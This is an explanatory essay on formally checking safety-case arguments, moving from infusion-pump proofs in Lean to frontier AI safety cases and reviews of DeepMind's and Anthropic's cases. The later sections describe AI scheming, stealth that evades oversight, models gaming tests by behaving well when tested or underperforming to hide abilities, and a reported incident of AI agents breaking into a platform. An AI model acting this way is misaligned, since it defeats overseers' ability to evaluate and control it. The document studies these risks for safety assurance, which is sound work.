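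### From an English claim to a proof in Lean

Engineers can fill in a valid template incorrectly. *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) reports that filled-in templates remained error-prone and that people still had to review them by hand. The researchers therefore connected their safety case editor to Lean, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

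Murphy and colleagues demonstrated an early version in January 2021 with a vending machine:

1. The engineer draws a model of the machine, showing its states and the events that move it from one to another.
2. The editor translates the model into Lean.
3. The engineer expresses the claim and each subclaim with patterns from a catalogue of about 30, such as "this never happens" or "this happens only after that". This avoids having to write Lean by hand.
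4. The software searches for a proof that the subclaims imply the claim, and returns a complete or partial one.

One of their lemmas shows how exact the claims have to become. To prove that the machine serves a drink only after someone has paid, the lemma requires both that the machine serves nothing before the payment and that a payment happens at some point. The second condition is needed because, in this kind of logic, "nothing before the payment" usually places no restriction on a run in which nobody ever pays, so a machine that gave away drinks all day would satisfy it. Most people reading the English sentence would assume that there was a payment without noticing the assumption.

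A successful search proves that the formal subclaims imply the formal claim. Engineers still need evidence that the subclaims are true, that the formulas mean what the English sentences mean, and that the model behaves like the machine.

In 2023, the group described ForeMoSt, a framework meant to spare engineers some of the detail of working with Lean. The group applied it to examples from the research literature, extending and checking existing safety cases and handling large models and several types of model. For one type, they considered only behaviour in discrete steps and assumed that components communicate synchronously, so the proof would not cover a fault that depended on a delayed message.

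These case studies show that the people who built the method can make it work, but not how many faults practising engineers would find with it or how long they would take. In *PLACIDUS*, which applied the templates to a family of infusion pumps, Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that formalising arguments is costly and that their case was narrow. They call for further testing, preferably with engineers in industry, whose procedures may be harder to formalise. They had also not yet produced evidence that their formulas correctly expressed the English claims.

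### The infusion pump in Lean

The infusion pump argument from earlier sections can be written in a few lines of Lean. As before, `p` is the prescribed rate, `s` the set rate, `m` the rate at which the motor pushes fluid, `g` the rate of flow due to gravity, and `f` the rate at which fluid reaches the patient.

```
theorem no_overdose (p s m g f : ℝ)
    (motor   : m ≤ s)
    (setting : s ≤ p)
    (gravity : g = 0)
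    (flow    : f = m + g) :
    f ≤ p := by linarith
```

The four labelled lines are the premises: three subclaims and a side-claim about what moves the fluid. The last line contains the conclusion, and `linarith` makes Lean search for a proof by simple arithmetic, which it finds.

If we delete the line labelled `gravity`, the proof search fails because the pump with its tube hanging open satisfies the remaining premises but not the conclusion. The prover therefore detects the fault in the original argument without any information about tubes or nurses.

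But the manufacturer's engineers only know to include `g` if they have thought of gravity. If they have not, they will write a different model:

```
theorem no_overdose' (p s m f : ℝ)
    (motor   : m ≤ s)
    (setting : s ≤ p)
    (flow    : f = m) :
    f ≤ p := by linarith
```

Lean accepts this too, and the proof is correct. But the premise `f = m` is false of the real pump, and Lean cannot check a premise against a physical device. Both versions also omit the drug's concentration, so neither theorem rules out an overdose from a bag that is too concentrated.

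The formal version is still useful, because no proof about `f` is possible until someone writes down how it relates to the motor. The English argument never included the sentence "only the motor moves fluid into the patient", but the engineers had to write it in Lean, and a nurse or a pump designer could now read it and object.

Harrison, Masci and colleagues treat these questions separately in their formal work on an intravenous infusion pump. To show that the pump meets some of the FDA's requirements for how people use it, they demonstrate that their model faithfully represents the device, that the properties they prove are equivalent to the requirements, and that the model has those properties. A prover can establish the last of these, but for the other two someone has to compare the model with the device and the formulas with the English requirements.

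### Rushby's case for checking arguments by machine

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, asks how confident we could be that a human reviewer would find the flaw if a sound safety case were altered slightly to make it unsound. He suspects we could not be very confident, because a real safety case is so large. He also thinks that its logic is mostly simple, which suits automatic provers. He would therefore formalise the parts of the argument that lend themselves to it and save expert reviewers' time for the parts that depend on judgement.

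He tried this on the control system with three hazards from SCSC's example. In simplified notation, the top step is:

`appropriate ∧ (∀h ∈ H, handled(h)) ⇒ safe`

This means that if the safety claim is appropriate for the system, and the system handles every hazard in the set H, then the system is safe. The prover cannot determine what belongs in H, so the reviewers read the hazard analysis and, if they accept it, add a statement that the document is good. The prover then treats the document's three hazards as the complete set. Rushby considered letting the prover select the true hazards from a set of all possible ones, but rejected this because it would suggest that such a set objectively exists.

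PVS, a prover developed at Rushby's institute, checked the example in seconds. It also listed every human judgement the proof depended on. This list may be more useful to a regulator than the proof, because it shows which documents someone has to read critically.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, returned to the same example and distinguished logic doubt, about whether the conclusion follows, from epistemic doubt, about whether our knowledge of the system is accurate and complete. A prover can largely remove logic doubt, but people have to examine epistemic doubt. As soon as he began to formalise the argument, he found that its paragraph about software integrity levels was not properly connected to the rest, though a person reading the prose could easily have assumed that it was.

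He then imagined a sceptical reviewer asking whether two of the hazards could occur together. The developers respond by adding the combination as a fourth hazard, with a rule that handling each of the two separately is enough to handle both. PVS accepts the argument both before and after this change. It could not have detected the missing combination, because the earlier version stated that there were only three hazards.

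Rushby also gives each premise a switch, so a reviewer can turn that premise off and see whether the system is still provably safe. In his example, the reviewer switches off the new rule, and the proof fails. The developers add a second argument, based on experience with a similar system, but the reviewer doubts that too. The developers and reviewer then agree on a premise that at least one of the two arguments is good, and the proof succeeds again. This may be reasonable if the two arguments are independent, but PVS does not check whether they are.

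In his 2010 proposal, Rushby wrote that whether mechanical checking is worthwhile "depends on whether unsoundness is a significant hazard to real safety cases", and he did not know whether it was. Provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered cast iron, but those arguments were formal verifications of designs, and he described the logic of safety cases as much simpler. Simple logic could still contain errors in a document of several thousand pages, where two connected statements may be far apart. He regarded experiments on whether formalisation helps as the most important future task.

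### Graydon's critique

Five years later, Graydon looked for the missing evidence. He searched four digital libraries for work on formal safety and security arguments, kept 72 papers based on their titles and abstracts, and narrowed these to twenty. Six of the twenty claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine would justify more confidence in its conclusion. None offered substantial evidence of this or any other benefit. Graydon selected the papers alone and read only the first sixty results when a list was very long, so he may have missed some proposals.

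Only one of the twenty tried to show there was a problem to solve. It cited Greenwell and colleagues' study of three safety cases as evidence that logical fallacies are common, and suggested that formal tools could catch them. Graydon replied that this would work only if the fallacies were formal. A formal fallacy remains visible when we replace the words with meaningless symbols, as in "if A then B; B; therefore A". Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy, and none was strictly formal. The table summarises why a prover might miss each kind.

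| Kind of fallacy | How it could survive a proof check |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasons, or the wrong conclusion | The author adds a rule that the conclusion follows from those premises |
| Ambiguous language | One symbol stands for two different things |
| Composition | The prover has no information about how the real parts interact |
| Hasty generalisation | The author adds the generalisation as a premise |
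| Omission of key evidence | The prover cannot know which evidence is key |
| Red herring | The prover ignores irrelevant premises, unless the author adds a rule that makes them count |

The Desert Bank program passes a proof check because it uses one symbol for both meanings of "bank". Using two symbols would block the proof, but someone would first have to notice that the word has two meanings.

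Graydon also objects to having people review only the parts that a machine cannot check. Suppose a premise gives the time a software task takes to run, which engineers measured assuming that nothing would interrupt the task. The premise may be harmless in one argument but disastrous in another where interruptions occur. A reviewer who sees only the premise and its test report cannot tell which, and so must follow the formal argument as well. This makes Rushby's hope of saving reviewers' time less plausible.

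Formal notation also excludes many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use safety cases to decide, for example, whether a change in operating procedure is acceptable. If they misunderstand a formal safety case and make more dangerous mistakes than the prover prevents, formalisation makes the system less safe.

People who formalise arguments also make mistakes. Graydon found two papers with a symbolic rule for GSN diagrams that prohibited one goal from directly supporting another, which the GSN standard explicitly allows. In another project, some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part of the argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

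He proposed five experiments to settle whether the benefits are worth the costs:

- **Finding formal fallacies.** One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. The researchers compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
- **Effort.** Volunteers translate an informal argument into logic while the researchers time them, allowing for practice and previous expertise.
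- **Readership.** People from the professions that use safety cases read a formal or an informal version. The researchers compare their speed and comprehension.
- **Filling in patterns.** Some volunteers fill in an argument pattern by hand and review it, while others use software that checks their entries. The researchers compare the number of defects.
- **Judging evidence.** Assessors decide whether the evidence is good enough for its purpose, using a formal or an informal argument. The researchers compare their speed and how far they agree.

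Graydon wrote that he hoped formalisation would help, and he did not claim that it fails. Of the authors he surveyed, he credited only Rushby with acknowledging that its benefit was still a hypothesis.

### How far the templates answer him

The templates partly answer Graydon's objection about readers, because an author can keep English sentences in the diagram and an expert can do the proof beforehand. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) takes a related approach. It puts machine-checked proofs about a security system called Tokeneer in the same document as informal claims, some of which still need manual review because they are hard to formalise. But when Lean checks a filled-in template, someone who can read both the formal claims and the English ones still has to confirm that they match.

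His point about formal fallacies is weaker than it first appears, because translation can turn an informal fallacy into a formal one. We need to know about gravity to see what is wrong with the pump argument in English, but once it is in symbols, anyone can see that the conclusion is about `f` and the premises don't mention `f`, even without knowing what `f` means. The airspace argument, the one clear faulty decomposition that Greenwell and colleagues found, also fails a purely formal test once its claim is about pairs of aircraft, so a template could have caught the kind of error that matters most here.

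Graydon could correctly reply that an author can always supply the missing link, as the pump's engineers did with `f = m`, but this replaces an omission with a false statement. Reviewers may find it easier to object to a false statement than to notice a missing one. If so, the templates help even though the prover cannot check whether the statement is true. But if reviewers approve "the parts cover the whole domain" as a formality, the templates only add a step. Graydon's experiments do not quite test this, because they compare formal with informal arguments. A closer test would use only English arguments and give the completeness condition to half of the reviewers.

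The condition is also least useful for open lists, such as the hazards of a real pump, where engineers most need it. Murphy and colleagues assume in their definition that someone can always determine whether a template's condition holds. This is reasonable for a closed list, such as the alarm states in a model, but not for an open one. To satisfy the template for an open list, the author must show that the list is complete, which requires the same hazard analysis as before.

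In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy and colleagues printed the completeness condition backwards. An author could satisfy the reversed version by entering a single empty set. Its subclaim would be trivially true, and the claim would appear to follow from nothing. Lean would not accept a proof that such a template is valid, so the machine-checked version presumably has the condition the right way round. But Lean does not check the English text, so an engineer who read only that would have the wrong condition.

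### Artificial intelligence and the cost of proof

A large part of the argument against formalisation in 2015 was its cost, which language models have since changed. In "autoformalisation", software translates ordinary language into a formal language that a prover can check. According to *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), recent work applies this to language models' own answers, because a persuasive answer can contain subtle but critical errors.

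Language models can also write the proofs. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes a talk about a data compression program for which AI wrote the formal specification, the code and 32,000 lines of proof. The original one-sentence requirement was that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. A person still had to review the formal version of that requirement or test it on examples, because the prover only checks that the program meets it. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the program compresses anything, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it.

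Specifications that allow too much are common enough to matter. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that lightweight automated tests helped to find this fault in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code. The method, property-based testing, generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. The specifications were for small programs rather than safety cases, so we can't infer from this figure how often a formalised safety claim would be too weak. Even so, people who work with formal methods every day can publish specifications that permit wrong answers.

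A possible improvement is to ask for less than an exact translation. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, distinguish formulas that are sufficient for the intended meaning from formulas that are necessary for it. Enforcing a sufficient formula guarantees what the speaker intended, while a necessary formula is true whenever the intended statement is true. Their method has a language model generate many candidate formulas, uses a solver to order them by logical strength, and searches for the weakest sufficient ones and the strongest necessary ones.

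In the pump example, the intended claim is that the patient never receives fluid faster than prescribed. The formula `m ≤ p`, which limits only the motor, is necessary, because the claim is false if the motor alone pumps faster than prescribed. It is not sufficient, because gravity can add to the flow. The formula `m + g ≤ p` is sufficient if nothing else moves fluid into the patient. The distinction is useful because a manufacturer who knew that `m ≤ p` was only necessary would not offer it as proof that the pump is safe.

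Acar and Goldweber checked their own proofs in Lean. But for statements in ordinary language, a language model checks whether one follows from another, and the guarantee holds only if the model never accepts an invalid inference. If the model failed to account for gravity, it could accept `m ≤ p` as sufficient, and the manufacturer would have a certificate for an argument that still contained the original mistake.

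## Decompositions in safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers began writing safety cases only recently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces most of this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. Both groups justified the method by its use in other safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage the risks of its most capable ("frontier") models.

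In most other industries, a regulator or customer reviews the safety case. A frontier AI developer usually writes the argument, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough, though some developers also invite outsiders to comment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a regular outside reviewer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own initiative. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for obligations it might later take on. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents that the companies use internally.

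### Three deadlines and a missing side-claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a hypothetical safety case for a model that criminals might use in cyberattacks. It starts from the template by Goemans and colleagues, in which the top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A company cannot test its model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on the company noticing a new kind of attack and switching the model off before the damage becomes severe.

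One claim in this argument is that the company needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The first subclaim is that monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day. The second concerns revising the safety case, and the third is that the company takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. If `d`, `r` and `s` are the days that detection, revision and shutdown take, and `w` is the time the company spends waiting between them, the total is:

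`d + r + s + w`

With one day each for detection and shutdown, the revision can take up to five days. But suppose the monitoring team spots an attack on a Friday evening, and the people who revise the safety case don't start until Sunday evening. Each activity could meet its deadline and the model would still be online for nine days. Barrett and colleagues therefore added a side-claim that the three activities happen one after another without delay. This sets `w` to zero and makes the step valid. Rushby's example of the system that must respond within 10 milliseconds has a similar gap.

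A company would struggle to show that it never pauses between three difficult tasks. An author could make the side-claim more realistic by allowing three days for the revision and two for delays.

The wording of the third subclaim also needs attention. A safety claim becomes false when the world changes, possibly days before anyone at the company knows. The side-claim works only if the last deadline starts when the company finishes its revision and concludes that the claim is false. A test of the emergency shutdown would also measure time from that conclusion.

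In another part of the argument, the author infers that an AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The evidence is that no new type of attack has caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection. But these two periods start at different moments. The company's seven days include the time before detection, and the historical figures leave out any losses from that time. If an attack goes unnoticed for a month, the figures omit a month of damage. The periods appear to match because both are seven days long.

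Barrett and colleagues made up the details for illustration and do not present this as a strong argument. They note, for example, that it considers only financial harm. Their checklist for authors includes a similar fault, in which "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down.

They also calculated confidence in the seven-day claim, using made-up confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three subclaims. Adding up the doubts in the subclaims guarantees a confidence of only 0.3 in the claim, even if the side-claim is certain. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with just seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They expect that level of confidence to be very hard to reach when a component is a prediction about people, such as whether executives would switch off a model that makes money.

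### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes an outside team's review of the case. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

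The reviewers, who included Bloomfield, followed Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. As Leveson recommends, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted any doubts. Their combined notes already included many of the faults they would later describe in detail. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety assurance noticed more faults on this first reading. So this informal argument was not especially hard to check, at least for six people who had studied the method and were looking for faults. A single reviewer might have missed much of what the group found.

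The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only research, a fault in the five-step argument would not be an example of a faulty approval.

The scope of the case was also unclear. DeepMind said it covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The diagram referred to "model X" and "deployment Y", as a template would, while the evidence came from particular models. It was hard to tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or included the software, tools and memory that turn it into an agent. The reviewers wanted this settled because the tests were mostly of the language model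 by itself.

Several important terms had no exact definition, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers have deployed it, and its ability to use that knowledge. In another paper, DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society does so, the company has to say what its own claim covers. To continue the review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

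The reviewers found no side-claims explaining why each set of subclaims was enough. They wanted the author to argue, for example, that a list was complete or that the subclaims did not interact. The tests of situational awareness show why such side-claims are useful. DeepMind describes three parts of the ability: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. But nine of its eleven tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A side-claim that the tests covered all three parts would have been easy to question. Without one, having eleven tests makes the coverage look better than it is.

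The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them. One of those ten was that AI agents may get weaker oversight than employees, especially if they produce more code than people can check. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, these omissions leave the top claim unsupported.

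### Whether harm needs both abilities

DeepMind's main argument is short enough to write in symbols. Let `H` mean that the model could cause severe harm, `S` that it has top human-level stealth, and `A` that it has basic situational awareness. The two premises are:

`H ⇒ S ∧ A`

`¬S ∨ ¬A`

The first premise is that severe harm needs both abilities, and the second is that the model lacks at least one of them. It follows that the model could not cause severe harm (`¬H`). This argument is valid, and a prover such as Lean would accept it.

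Under the heading "Logical validity", the reviewers object that one ability might be enough. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could learn what it needs from its instructions, and a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. If these objections are right, they show that the first premise is false, not that the argument is invalid.

The first premise serves as a side-claim because it explains why lacking one ability is enough for safety. A reviewer has to ask what supports it, as with the side-claim that only the infusion pump's motor can move fluid. The reviewers do this elsewhere in their paper, where they treat the premise as a theory and examine the sources DeepMind cites for it. They conclude that these sources show that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum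 for severe harm.

They recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are absent. The premises would then be:

`H ⇒ S ∨ A`

`¬S ∧ ¬A`

This argument is also valid. The table shows when each version of the first premise rules out severe harm.

| Abilities the model has | If harm needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and awareness | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Stealth only | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
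| Awareness only | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Neither | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The change would make the case much harder to support. Suppose that, despite the tests, there is a 10% chance that the model has stealth and a 10% chance that it has awareness. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that the model has both abilities and a 19% chance that it has at least one. DeepMind's version therefore looks far stronger on the same evidence. But DeepMind tested both abilities in the same general way, by giving the model tasks and observing its behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly on such tests could hide both abilities at once, so the chance that it has both could be as high as 10%.

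Even the reviewers' version might not support DeepMind's top claim. The reviewers argue elsewhere that a person's mistake, such as giving a model too much access, could lead to severe harm when the model has neither ability. If so, `H ⇒ S ∨ A` is also false, and showing that the model lacks both abilities would establish only a narrower claim about scheming.

### A top claim that covers more than scheming

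The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it may do so openly, for example if they specified its goal badly. The text of DeepMind's paper, however, is mostly about scheming, in which a model pursues such goals covertly.

Let `K` mean that the model could cause severe harm by scheming. If the premise about stealth and awareness applies only to scheming, as the text suggests, the argument establishes `¬K`. To get from there to the top claim, DeepMind would need another side-claim:

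`H ⇒ K`

This would mean that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could do so by scheming. Without this assumption, the step to the top claim is invalid. If we instead read the premise as covering all severe harm, the step is valid, but DeepMind's reasons for the premise are still mostly about scheming. A reader could accept the premise in its narrow sense and then accept the broad top claim without noticing the change. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the top claim to scheming in a particular deployment or adding subclaims about other kinds of harm.

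The reviewers believed DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. That assumption appears in the diagram as a subclaim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses it to argue that a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight has stopped nearly all employees from sabotaging their companies.

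The reviewers offer two main counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe. Both events were accidents, so they refute the claim that people under oversight cannot cause severe harm, but not the claim that they cannot do so by deliberate sabotage. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the safety case covers all severe harm or only harm through scheming.

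### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of the ways its models could cause harm. This seems to be a side-claim about completeness. Most of the others divide misalignment into kinds, such as known or unknown, and present in all situations or only some.

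One claim is that severe, unknown misalignment present in all situations is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so reaching "very unlikely" requires a side-claim that the four are at least partly independent. For example, if models could recognise tests and behave well during them, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones could be misleading.

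METR reviewed this section of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

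The models could be safe even if the argument for their safety is bad, as with the industrial press and its unmentioned guard. METR's agreement should therefore not count as approval of Anthropic's argument. It also stays valid for less time than approval of the argument would, because limited ability stops being a reason for safety once the company trains a more capable model. The conclusion might have lasted longer if the safeguards had been the main reason.

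METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk from automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reader who looked only for agreement on the overall risk would miss this possible crossing, which might call for different precautions.

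How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see and publish. METR (2026) had access to an unredacted report when it reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. After reading examples missing from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

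METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them, but readers could not weigh the redacted evidence themselves.

Outsiders can often check a decomposition even when the evidence is secret. To judge whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim they support, a reader needs the claims, side-claims and definitions, which a company can often publish without the supporting test results. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly suggest that developers who withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

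### Two proposals from 2026

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice behind it. The success of safety cases in other industries doesn't justify using them for AI if developers leave out the techniques those industries use. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that developers test a finished model and then argue it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

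They want safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Developers would identify hazards first, remove or reduce them where they can, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The argument would then refer to this work, adding evidence that tests alone cannot provide, such as why the developers expected a training method to reduce deception.

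Feakins and colleagues draw an example in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument examines two hazardous events: the model helps someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. They present the two events only as examples. There is no fixed list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, so an engineer who copied the diagram would still have to argue that its list of events was complete.

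Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry more about whether the person who signs off on a safety case understands it. A company that releases models quickly and uses AI to write its documents could have an impressive safety case that nobody there properly understands. To prevent this, the paper proposes an "Understanding Basis", which would explain why the available analysis is good enough for the decision, and a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker would claim to understand that analysis well enough to decide.

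The decision-maker would have to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company framed the decision that way. For each, they would show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive need not know how a test works if only its result matters, but should not sign if the decision depends on an assumption that they cannot follow and have no good reason to trust.

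One proposed exercise gives the decision-maker a plausible but logically flawed argument written by a machine. If many people took this test, the results would also provide some of the missing data on how often reviewers overlook faulty steps. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not tried them on anyone, so they do not know whether passing one shows real understanding. A busy executive could also learn to pass the tests without giving the safety case much more thought.

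They did try writing the documents for an invented robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. In this twelve-week exercise, they first considered using DeepMind's safety case as part of the company's own. It did not fit, partly because it assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They suggest that DeepMind's argument was therefore more about how well people would control the model than about what the model could not do. DeepMind's case also covered only severe harm, while the company wanted to keep any losses below $10 million.

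The team then limited the agent to product development, added controls to the system, and changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. This is a sensible response to a failed argument, because weakening the claim or changing the system can help more than adding another subclaim. They recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case that states its conditions of use, as component makers do in other industries. They also doubt that arguments from inability will work for the most capable models for much longer. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where they see signs of both stealth and situational awareness.

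### The developers' side

Developers can reasonably reply that critics are holding early work to the standards of mature industries. Buhl and colleagues, whom Feakins and colleagues quote, wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. Goemans and colleagues offered a template, and other researchers have called their own work sketches. Later authors can fix a gap in a sketch, and the gap need not mean that anyone approved an unsafe model.

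DeepMind also made criticism possible by publishing its argument. The reviewers praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish those tests. They found the case unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model, and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing of DeepMind's. They also worried that their criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases. Counting the faults in published cases would be an unfair way to compare companies, because a company that published only a reassuring summary would have given the reviewers far less to object to.

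Some of the faults they list are also departures from the guidance they chose to apply. That guidance discourages arguments in which either of two subclaims would be enough, because an author often needs both to be adequately confident. But such an argument can be valid, as DeepMind's is. An undefined top claim or a missing side-claim is more serious, because it would make the step hard to judge under any method.

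Time is a difficulty for both developers and reviewers. DeepMind limited its conclusion to the models it had tested and their immediate successors within four months. The outside review came out almost a year after the safety case, and a single round took three months. If DeepMind had waited for that round before relying on the conclusion, little of the four months would have remained. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early, then asked for the missing information. A quick check of the top claim, definitions and side-claims before anyone examines the tests would suit fast releases better, although it would not replace a full review.

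### What the law requires

US state laws do not yet let an outside reviewer reject an AI developer's safety case, as nuclear and offshore regulators can in their industries. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and incident reports from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws give outsiders more information, but a framework describes how a company intends to manage risk and need not contain a complete argument that a particular model is safe.

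Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Whether they catch faulty decompositions will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed every procedure in its framework without checking whether the subclaims in its safety case were enough to establish the top claim.
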